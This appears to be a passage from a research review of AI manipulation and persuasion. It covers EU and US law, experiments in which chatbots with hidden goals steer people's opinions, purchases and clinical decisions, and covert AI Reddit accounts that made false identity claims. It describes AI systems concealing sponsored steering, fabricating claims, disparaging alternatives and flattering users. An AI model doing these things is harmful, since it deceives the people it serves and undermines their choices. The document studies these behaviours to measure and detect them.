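These sources probably sound more like everyday speech, but they do not supply the missing facts. An annotator who watches a reality show still can't be sure what a participant intended, and the programme's editors may have cut the remark that would explain it. None of the four corpora is designed around selling, so a good score on them would be weak evidence about a chatbot that recommends hotels.

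### What the law requires

Legal definitions are narrower than most philosophical ones, because they usually require an effect on people's decisions and sometimes proof of harm. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain manipulative AI systems. The ban has applied since February 2025 and has four main elements:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
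2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, say that it can cover a system even if nobody meant the system to manipulate people, for instance because it learned manipulative techniques during training. This reading is closer to Klenk's account than to Noggle's. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. The Act's preamble adds that common, lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

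One overpriced hotel room would probably not count as significant harm, even if the room count were false. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A site that targeted impulsive visitors would probably not fall under this second ban unless their impulsiveness was linked to one of these, such as a disability.

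Consumer law fits the hotel case better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading practices likely to make the average consumer take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise take. These practices include giving false information about availability and presenting true information deceptively. In 2019, for example, Booking.com agreed with European consumer authorities to make clear that "last room available" referred only to rooms offered on its own site.

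The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, which is the legal version of the argument that some tactics are wrong by definition. One is falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time, in order to get an immediate decision. An authority therefore has to show that the deadline was false, but not that it had any effect on the average consumer.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The Commission does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

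A scarcity label would help with some of these elements and not others:

| What an authority must show | Where it matters | What the label contributes | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company made a claim about scarcity | EU and US consumer law | A great deal, because it locates the claim | A dated copy of the page |
| The claim was false or misleading | EU and US consumer law | Nothing | Stock and price records, and the page as a whole |
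| The claim was likely to affect a purchase | EU and US consumer law | A little, because scarcity is a reason to hurry | Consumer tests or sales data |
| The system used a manipulative or deceptive technique | AI Act | A starting point for an investigation | How the system works and selects its messages |
| It impaired people's ability to decide | AI Act | Nothing | Comparisons with people who did not see the message |
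| It exploited a listed vulnerability | AI Act | Nothing | Targeting rules and data about the users |
| People suffered harm | AI Act and US unfairness rule | Nothing | Financial losses or other injuries |

The false room count is the easiest version to challenge, since stock records could prove it untrue. A true count targeted at impulsive visitors is much harder to challenge, because it contains no false statement and the loss to each guest may be small. US law can treat small losses to many people as substantial injury, but a company could argue that visitors could have avoided the loss by checking another site. An authority would need the targeting rules and evidence that impulsive visitors booked rooms they would otherwise have turned down.

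## Does finding a tactic show that it changes minds?

Proving that a hotel invented its room count wouldn't show that the false count led anyone to book. Experiments with chatbots suggest that the number of manipulative tactics in a conversation poorly predicts how much people change their minds.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They measured how often the model used manipulative cues (its propensity) and how much people changed after talking with it (its efficacy). These measures are proxies for process harm and outcome harm, respectively.

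They assigned people at random to three groups:

- The "manipulate" group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative cues.
- The "goal-only" group talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. Its instructions ruled out deception and invented facts.
- The control group read cards that favoured one side.

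Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after, then had chances to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a small bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a £1 bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements and could trade some of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

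The researchers looked for eight cues. The examples here are imaginary lines from a chatbot arguing for high-speed rail.

| Cue | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False promise | Offers a reward that it can't deliver and that is unlikely to come | "Your rent will halve within a year." |
| False urgency or scarcity | Presses for a decision by stressing limited time or supply | "You need to decide today." |
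| Appeal to guilt | Makes people feel they are doing wrong | "You'd be letting your children down." |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a danger or invents one | "Without it, whole towns will die." |
| Othering and maligning | Gives a group bad qualities or blames it unfairly | "Only selfish landowners object." |
| Social conformity pressure | Pushes people to follow a group's norms | "Everyone sensible already agrees." |
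| Doubt in one's environment | Undermines trust in other people, institutions or the media | "The papers won't tell you the truth." |
| Doubt in one's perception | Undermines people's trust in their own judgement or memory | "You're probably misremembering the delays." |

Despite the name, the definition of false urgency doesn't require the deadline to be false.

### How reliable was the judge?

The researchers used a language model (an "LLM judge") instead of human annotators to look for the cues in every response from the policy experiments. They first checked it on clear examples labelled by professors with relevant expertise, where it had an accuracy of 94.8%, a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 93.8%.

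The judge did much worse on a harder set of responses that an earlier version of it had flagged. Measured against two human raters' labels, its accuracy was 57.3% and its precision was 69.9%. On a small sample from this set, experts' agreement with the judge had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15, and their agreement with lay raters was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge had learned a more stable idea of manipulation than lay raters have. But 0.15 is also close to chance, so it is weak support for the judge's labels in borderline cases.

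The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses from the "manipulate" model and 8.8% from the goal-only model. The most common cues were fear, othering and guilt. The 8.8% figure is less certain, because if the judge wrongly flagged just 4% of clean responses, about two-fifths of the responses it flagged from the goal-only model would be false alarms. Such errors are less likely to explain the gap between the models, because the same judge labelled both.

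### More cues, similar results

The table shows the share of people in each group who changed their view or acted on it, calculated from the counts in the paper. "Strengthened" covers people who began neutral or on the model's side and moved at least halfway towards full agreement. "Flipped" covers people who began on the other side and crossed to the model's side.

| Topic | Outcome | Cards | Goal-only | "Manipulate" | Reliable difference between the two AI groups? |
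|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | No |
| | Flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | No |
| | Signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | No |
| | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | No |
| Finance | Strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | Yes |
| | Flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | No |
| | Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | No |
| | Invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | No |
| Health | Strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | Yes |
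| | Flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | Yes |
| | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | No |
| | Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | No |

In policy and finance, talking to either model usually moved people more than the cards did. But instructions to manipulate made a reliable difference on only three of the twelve outcomes. The researchers counted cues only for policy, where the "manipulate" model used them in more than three times as many responses as the other model, but the instructions made no reliable difference on any of the four outcomes.

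The cues could still have had a modest effect that went undetected, because the margin of error on the difference in flipped policy views is about 6 percentage points either way. Before rounding, the "manipulate" group also had the higher share on all twelve outcomes. This pattern may reflect a small advantage, but the twelve results aren't independent because many of them involve the same people.

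The experiment also did not compare manipulation with its absence, because the goal-only model still used manipulative cues in 8.8% of its responses. Conversations lasted at least five exchanges, so if these cues were spread evenly, more than a third of goal-only conversations would have contained one. The two sets of instructions also differed in more than the cues, because only the goal-only model was told not to deceive.

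The health results show how much the comparison matters. The goal-only model strengthened people's preferences less than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cards may have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from a focus group. People also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other topics. Results from India differed reliably from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

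The researchers then looked at individual cues. People changed less in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those where the model maligned a group or sowed doubt about their environment. These are correlations, so they don't show that fear backfires or that maligning works. The researchers also did not correct for the number of tests. With eight cues and four outcomes, there could be up to 32 tests, of which one or two would look significant by chance. They also revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

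The choice of policy could also produce a correlation. A proposal to end tax breaks for private schools, for example, has an obvious group to malign. If people also happened to have weak views on that proposal, maligning would be correlated with large changes of mind without causing them.

### Guilt and giving

*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* raises the same problem in a simpler setting. In each of 1,017 conversations, one online worker tried to persuade another to donate part of their earnings to Save the Children, and 53.6% of those asked gave something. Three language models labelled the persuaders' turns with strategies from 11 categories.

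The categories explained very little. The researchers used McFadden's pseudo *R*², which compares how well two models fit the outcomes:

pseudo *R*² = 1 − ln *L*(with strategies) ÷ ln *L*(without strategies)

Here *L* is the probability that a model assigns to the donations that actually happened. A score of 0 means knowing the strategies doesn't help predict donations. The score was about 0.015 whichever language model supplied the labels. Given one random donor and one random non-donor, a model given only the categories would rank the donor higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

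This is partly because the labels are crude. Persuaders used four or five strategies in a typical conversation, and appeals to norms or morality appeared in 72% of conversations, so the presence of such an appeal hardly distinguishes one conversation from another. Labelling errors would also hide some real links between strategies and outcomes.

Two strategies stood out. People donated in 32.7% of conversations with a guilt appeal and 56.0% of those without one. They donated in 72.2% of conversations that used reciprocity, such as an offer to match the donation, and 52.2% of those that didn't. The gap for guilt was about 23 points with each of the three labelling models, so it probably doesn't depend on which model did the labelling. But all three models labelled the same conversations, so their agreement can't show whether guilt put people off or persuaders turned to guilt when people were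 already refusing.

The timing of the appeals points towards the second explanation. The donation rate was 45.9% when guilt first appeared early in the conversation, 34.3% when it appeared in the middle and 15.6% when it appeared late. Only the last figure differed reliably from the rate without guilt. Persuaders may turn to guilt late because their other appeals have already failed. Reciprocity could look more effective than it is, because people may offer to match a donation once the other person has shown interest.

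### How a useful tactic can look harmful

Suppose a charity's fundraisers talk to 200 people. Half are willing, and 80% of them would give without a guilt appeal. The other half are reluctant, and only 20% of them would. Suppose also that a guilt appeal raises the chance of giving by 10 percentage points in both groups, but the fundraisers use it mostly on the reluctant.

| | With guilt: people | With guilt: donors | Without guilt: people | Without guilt: donors |
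|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 10 | 9 (90%) | 90 | 72 (80%) |
| Reluctant | 60 | 18 (30%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| Total | 70 | 27 (39%) | 130 | 80 (62%) |

Guilt helps in both groups, yet the totals make it look as if guilt lowers giving by 23 points, the same gap as in the real conversations. The apparent effect has two parts:

apparent effect = true effect on those who heard the tactic + difference that would have existed anyway

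The true effect is +10 points. But without any guilt, only 29% of the people who heard the appeal would have given, compared with 62% of the others. This 33-point gap is larger than the 10-point benefit.

The example shows only that the figures don't rule out guilt having worked in the real conversations. If researchers knew beforehand how willing each person was to give, they could compare equally willing people who did and didn't hear a guilt appeal. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* adjusts for people's mood and interest, and guilt still goes with less giving. But the mood and interest scores are based on what people said during the conversation, so they may partly result from the guilt appeal itself.

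Chatbots can produce the same pattern, because they also respond to what people say. If a model uses fear appeals only after milder arguments have failed, fear appeals will look less effective than they are.

### Can tactics pick the winning argument?

Predicting which argument will persuade someone is easier than finding out why it does, because a tactic can help with prediction even if it doesn't itself change anyone's mind. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, used pairs of replies from Reddit's Change My View forum. In each pair, the person who started the discussion had credited only one reply with changing their mind. Both replies had similar subject matter, so a model couldn't identify the credited one just by recognising the topic.

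A language model analysed each reply for the six broad groups of techniques from SemEval's news competition, such as simplification and attacks on reputation. It then scored each group from 1 to 10 for how much it contributed to the reply's persuasiveness. A small neural network used these scores to pick the winner.

| Model | Best result without strategies | Neural network using strategy scores |
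|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 62.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.5% | 62.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 60.4% | 64.5% |

The strategy scores improved every model's accuracy, but only by 1 to 4 points, and the margin of error on each model's accuracy is about 3 points with 807 test pairs. The best system still chose the wrong reply more than a third of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. The strategy scores also include the language model's judgment of how persuasive each technique was, so a plain record of which techniques were present might well do worse.

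Labruna and colleagues also tried to predict how much people gave in the donation conversations. Their system's typical error was 4.63, apparently in dollars, while the average gift was $2.17. Two simple prompts did far worse, with errors above 100, but always guessing the average gift would have been a tougher baseline.

### What happens when researchers choose the strategy?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) assigned strategies at random in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which avoided the problem with guilt and giving. Their three experiments included 76,977 UK adults, most of whom discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The model followed one of eight sets of instructions, which included telling stories, showing that other people agree, appealing to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which draws out the listener's views before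 arguing. One set simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the simple instruction. The choice of strategy didn't depend on how stubborn the listener was, so these differences are much better evidence than the donation figures that a strategy itself changes minds.

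The researchers also counted checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between experimental conditions. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.015 for donations, because averages over many people are much easier to predict than one person's decision.

The experiments randomly assigned instructions rather than numbers of claims, and the instructions could have changed other things too. A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing the effect of the number of claims. Unrestricted AI was 4.1 points more persuasive than elite debaters who had practised against it. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation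 to 12, and its advantage disappeared. This still doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the restriction also changed the length and speed of the messages.

Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people were largely unable to tell them apart. The number of claims may therefore have worked partly as a peripheral cue, impressing listeners regardless of what the claims said. A tactic detector would miss most of this because it would give the same label, such as "evidence" or "concreteness", to a conversation with one fact and one with 37.

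Facts may also matter less when nobody is trying to persuade. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. The AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and gave facts about the charity more often. People rated its advice as much more convincing than the human advice. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, with no reliable difference between them.

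The AI's instructions were to discuss the decision, not to raise donations. The amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. When asked the question directly, outside a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. It seems to have adapted to the people it was advising, and it affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations. People may therefore have rated it as convincing partly because it agreed with them.

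### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether guilt works, researchers could randomly choose, before each conversation, whether the chatbot's third reply would contain a guilt appeal. They would keep everything else as similar as possible, including the reply's length and the number and accuracy of its claims. Participants would say how willing they were to give at the start and decide whether to give real money at the end. Researchers would contact them again months later.

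The analysis would compare everyone assigned to hear a guilt appeal with everyone assigned not to, even if the chatbot sometimes failed to follow instructions. Dropping the conversations where it failed could bring back the original problem, since a chatbot might fail more often with certain people. A detector would be useful for checking whether the chatbot used the guilt appeal and whether it added other tactics.

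Such a study would have to be large. If about half the participants would give anyway, a study needs about 1,600 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a change of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 2-point change takes nearly 10,000 per group. Testing eight cues separately against one control group would take about 14,000 people in total, even for the 5-point change.

A smaller study could switch each cue on or off independently, so that every conversation provided evidence about all eight. About 3,200 people would then be enough to estimate each cue's average effect. But a typical conversation would contain four manipulative cues, which might sound absurd and could make each one less effective. Switching each cue on less often would reduce this problem but require more people.

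Researchers can't ethically frighten people into harmful decisions, so the stakes would have to stay low. The results would apply best to small choices, such as giving away a bonus.

### Do the effects last outside experiments?

Sceptics think that even well-measured effects will shrink in ordinary life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than changing their mind in a paid study. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful, but much smaller than the price of running a chatbot might suggest. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, which introduces the Gemini study for Google DeepMind, cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting may not predict behaviour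 elsewhere.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 follow-up, the effect of talking to AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 points after five to ten months. AI at first raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

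A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. Opinions remained 1.9 points higher after a single conversation (median length 14 minutes), while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effects also extend to behavior, as with the donations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a shopping chatbot changed which books people chose.

Chatbots may also have less trouble than campaigns getting people's attention. A campaign has to interrupt people, whereas hundreds of millions already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Someone who asks a chatbot which mortgage to choose is already attentive, and may come back with another question tomorrow. Researchers have yet to measure the cumulative effect of such conversations.

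## What tactics do AI systems use when they sell or advise, and do people notice?

A chatbot that recommends products also describes the alternatives, which advertisements usually don't. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, tests how far a chatbot can steer people's choices when it is told to favour some products.

### Choosing a book

In early 2026, the researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book. Some used a search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

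| Condition | What happened to sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | Came first on each page of results, with no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | Came first in the list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | The chatbot had instructions to steer people towards them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with disclosure | The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
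| Chat, concealed persuasion | The chatbot had instructions to steer people and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from search to chat made no reliable difference by itself. The instruction to persuade raised the share from 26.8% to 61.2%, and there were no reliable differences between the five models.

The stakes were low, though. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead, and between 61% and 70% of each group took the dollar, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. People the chatbot had steered kept their books about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues see this as evidence that the chatbot had created real interest in the books. We would also expect this result if most participants had no strong preference to begin with, and it might be harder for a chatbot to change a more important choice, such as which mortgage to take.

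The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. Only about a third had initially kept their book, so a 5-point drop means that roughly one in seven of those people changed their mind. Sponsorship was random, so they had no reason to think the book was worse than the others, but they may have disliked being steered.

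### Eleven tactics

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, two researchers read samples of the conversations and listed the tactics. Three language models then labelled all 1,207 conversations from the persuasion conditions using that list, and a label counted only if all three chose it. The examples here are invented.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive amplification | Praises a book more strongly than the catalogue does | "An absolute must-read" |
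| Social proof | Uses popularity as a reason to choose it | "Book clubs everywhere adore it" |
| Personalisation | Ties it to the reader's stated tastes | "You like slow mysteries, so this is perfect for you" |
| Embellishment | Makes plausible claims that the catalogue can't confirm | "It changed the whole genre" |
| Hard fabrication | Makes claims that the catalogue contradicts | Gives a rating of 3.9 as 4.6 |
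| Sponsorship legitimisation | Presents sponsorship as a sign of quality | "Sponsored, so you know it's a strong pick" |
| Active hedging | Adds caveats or warnings about a book | "Be warned, it's very long" |
| Understated description | Gives no reason to be interested | "A crime novel set in Leeds" |
| Negative contrast | Compares it badly with another recommended book | "Less gripping than the first one" |
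| Negative embellishment | Makes plausible complaints that the catalogue can't confirm | "Many readers give up halfway" |
| Negative fabrication | Makes complaints that the catalogue contradicts | Says a highly rated book has poor reviews |

The first six tactics make a book sound more attractive, and the other five make it sound less attractive. In the ordinary persuasion condition, strong praise was 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of unsponsored books. The gap was 65 points for personalisation, 43 for embellishment and 33 for social proof, but only 3 for outright fabrication. Hedging was 55 points more common for unsponsored books, and flat description 42 points more common.

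The researchers then looked for links between these gaps and people's choices. For a promotional tactic *k*, they calculated

Δₖ = share of sponsored descriptions with the tactic − share of other descriptions with it

and reversed the sign for the five negative tactics. They estimated how the chance of choosing a sponsored book changed with each Δₖ, while holding the other ten constant. Hedging had the strongest association, at 20.9 percentage points for a change in Δ from 0 to 1. Suppose the chatbot describes one sponsored book and four others, and adds caveats to three of the four. Δ is then 0.75, and the model predicts that the reader is about 16 points more likely to choose the sponsored book than if the chatbot had added no caveats. Flat description came next at 18.9 points, followed by personalisation at 11.8.

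Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots persuaded people more by diminishing the alternatives than by praising the sponsored books. The evidence for this is weaker than the coefficients suggest, because the chatbots praised almost every sponsored book. With very few conversations without praise for comparison, the analysis could have missed a large effect of praise.

The chatbots also chose their own tactics, which creates the same problem as with guilt and charitable giving. A chatbot may say little about the other books because the reader already likes the sponsored one.

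### What a list made for single advertisements misses

The flat description is hard to classify with the labels that researchers created for advertisements. A chatbot recommending two pairs of running shoes might spend 80 words on the first, explaining how well the soles grip wet sand and how many runners have bought them, and describe the second as "a lightweight shoe for everyday use". A detector trained on Kumar and colleagues' labels could report concreteness and social proof for the first pair. It would find nothing in the second description, which is accurate and contains no tactic, even though the difference between the two descriptions might decide which pair the customer buys.

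Kumar and colleagues' label for comparison would not apply either, because the chatbot never compares the shoes. A reader can detect the steering only by reading both descriptions together and checking what the chatbot could have written about the second pair. The two researchers who annotated the book study could make that check because they saw the catalogue entry for every book, but they still agreed less often about flat descriptions than about any other tactic.

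Description length is a rougher measure, but it requires no judgement. Descriptions of sponsored books averaged 67 words longer than the others in the ordinary persuasion condition, and 29 words longer when the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing. These instructions reduced the gap in flat descriptions from 42 points to 8, but left a 38-point gap in hedging. Caveats are harder to object to because an honest adviser would also mention that a book is very long.

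Even the word count would not reveal that the chatbot had left out a product. To detect the omission, a reviewer would need a record of what the chatbot's search returned.

Customers can make unequal treatment harder by asking for all the options in the same format. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a user request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the preference for sponsored products in all twelve models it tested, except when the sponsored product was harmful. The experiment measured what the models recommended, not what people would buy, but it suggests that customers can get a fairer answer without first detecting any tactic.

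### What the "Sponsored" label did

In the book experiment, the warning and labels roughly doubled detection accuracy, from 17.9% to 35.1%. The share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Based on the paper's standard errors, the 95% range runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The warning and labels may have modestly reduced the share choosing a sponsored book, but they clearly did not bring it down to the level seen with the search page.

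The comparison has two weaknesses. Participants saw the warning and labels together, so their separate effects are unknown. The researchers also ran the disclosure condition about two weeks after the ordinary persuasion condition, with new participants. They recruited both groups in the same way, so this probably matters little.

The labels may have had so little effect partly because they identified the sponsored books without changing what the chatbot wrote. A reader who saw "Sponsored" beside one book would still read caveats about the other four, and nothing marked those caveats as part of the selling. The chatbots used almost the same tactics with and without the labels, except that with them they sometimes presented sponsorship as a recommendation.

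People may have seen the labels and still scored low on detection, because the survey question was whether the system had been biased or had steered them. Someone who saw a "Sponsored" label, considered it ordinary advertising and answered "no" would score zero.

In an earlier experiment, many people overlooked the label on a chatbot's advertisements. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that guessed each user's interests and personality from the conversation, picked a product related to the topic, and worked it into its reply. They gave each of 179 people one of three versions: no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements, or advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply.

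Products came up about eight times in an average conversation, and between 67% and 88% of people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands. Fewer recognised them as advertising, and one participant "felt like it was just giving suggestions". About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it. Only four people clicked on it, fewer than asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop showing them.

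Participants gave the highest ratings for helpfulness and credibility to the version with unlabelled advertisements that ran on GPT-4o, the more capable of the study's two models. Only about 30 people tested each combination of model and version, so small differences in ratings could be due to chance. After the researchers explained what the chatbot had been doing, participants across the study called the practice intrusive and worried that it was manipulative.

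A disclosure can therefore fail because people don't see it, or because they see it and still find the recommendation convincing. A larger label would help with the first problem but probably not the second.

### Tactics that nobody requested

The chatbots in these experiments had instructions to sell. Poungpeth and colleagues examined what models do without such instructions. They took 40 questions from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. Five models answered each question while another model played the user in 15 different styles, such as argumentative or upset. The researchers ran each combination once with minimal instructions and once with instructions to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

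The researchers compared the models' replies with 372 popular human comments on the same questions. The table gives the share of replies that contained each technique. Some of the figures are calculated from the differences given in the paper.

| Technique | AI, no request to persuade | Humans | AI told to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% | 77.4% |
| Framing (stressing one side of an issue) | 34.3% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
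| Encouraging reflection | 21.3% | 2.7% | 3.7% |

All but 3 of the 7,657 AI replies contained at least one of the 40 persuasion techniques, compared with 63.4% of the human comments. But one of those techniques, logical appeal, includes giving reasons, which any explanation has to do. It was most common, at 82%, on the forum where people ask for simple explanations. The AI replies were also often long, which left more room for techniques. The total is therefore better evidence of how broad the labels are than of persuasive intent.

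Humans relied more than the models on negative emotion and personal testimony, and only humans made threats. The models changed their approach with the subject. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of their replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. Such encouragement may be kind and appropriate, but Poungpeth and colleagues warn that constant affirmation could reinforce a harmful belief or discourage someone from seeking professional help.

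When the models had instructions to persuade, they mostly stopped encouraging people to reflect on the question, with such encouragement falling from 21.3% to 3.7%. This is perhaps the most useful result for detection. As with flat descriptions, the warning sign is an omission, which a detector that looks only for persuasive content would miss. The users were simulated, so the audit can't show how real people would respond or whether they would notice.

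### Covert accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on Reddit's Change My View forum without its members' knowledge or consent. The accounts used invented personal and professional identities, and Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Moderators later released the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them.

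The accounts disagreed with the other person in 93.3% of comments, which is the purpose of the forum, but they also conceded or accepted something in 72.6%. They cited outside sources, such as studies or laws, in 74.8% and claimed personal experience in 64.7%. Formal credentials were rare, at 3.9%. The accounts made first-person identity claims, such as "I work in tech", in 42.9% of comments.

All of those identity claims were false because software wrote them, but a detector that didn't know this could label them only as personal testimony. The models in the everyday audit used testimony less than humans did, so the covert accounts were adding a technique that models' replies usually lack.

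Jaidka and Ahmed also looked for cues that encourage mental shortcuts. The most common, found in 43.8% of comments, was using vivid cases as evidence of how often something happens. The paper's summary gives confirmation bias similar prominence, but by the paper's own counts it appeared in 24.4% of comments, fifth of the eight types.

The analysis doesn't connect the tactics to the outcome of each discussion, so these figures don't show which tactics changed anyone's mind. They also may not show what the models would normally write. For each post, the system generated 16 replies and used an AI judge to pick the most persuasive, so the tactics in the final comments partly reflect the judge's selections.

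### Do people notice?

The Zurich researchers told the forum's moderators about the accounts only after the experiment ended. Controlled experiments give a better idea of how often people notice steering while it happens.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three AI assistants, and rated them again. The first assistant tried to help, the second had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

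In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases when the AI had only a hidden goal, 59.6% when it also had a list of tactics, and 28.3% when it was a helpful assistant. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% for the hidden goal alone and 35.8% for the helpful assistant.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. Adding the tactics made no reliable difference, much as instructions to use manipulative cues added little in Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments.

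In financial conversations, the assistant with the list tried to make the user feel good in 29.8% of its replies and diverted attention in 23.1%. It seldom used the tactics people might expect from a pushy salesperson, such as urgency (3.0%) and guilt (2.4%).

Doctors did no better in their own field. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians made decisions about anonymised neurocritical care cases with help from an AI model. Each physician used the model under two sets of hidden instructions, one steering towards the correct decision and the other towards a harmful one. Physicians made harmful decisions 2% of the time under the first set and 49% of the time under the second, and experience gave no clear protection.

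The next table compares how many people noticed.

| Experiment | AI's hidden instructions | What counts as noticing | Share who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Persuade | Reporting bias when asked | 22.3% |
| Books | Persuade and conceal it | Reporting bias when asked | 14.6% |
| Financial decisions | Promote a harmful option | Mentioning signs of a hidden motive, unprompted | 13.2% |
| Financial decisions | The same, with a list of tactics | Mentioning signs of a hidden motive, unprompted | 28.9% |
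| Emotional decisions | Promote a harmful option | Mentioning signs of a hidden motive, unprompted | 8.1% |
| Emotional decisions | The same, with a list of tactics | Mentioning signs of a hidden motive, unprompted | 9.7% |
| Clinical cases | Steer towards harm | Reporting anything unusual | 26% of physicians who made a harmful decision |

Unprompted comments probably understate suspicion, since people may not mention their doubts, while a direct question can overstate it by suggesting that there was something to find. This matters in the book experiment, where each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. The search group's average score was 2.9%, and those who reported bias were right about 24.4% of the books they named. About 12% of the group must therefore have reported bias, although their answers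 were little better than guessing. Active persuasion raised the share who suspected something by only about 10 percentage points.

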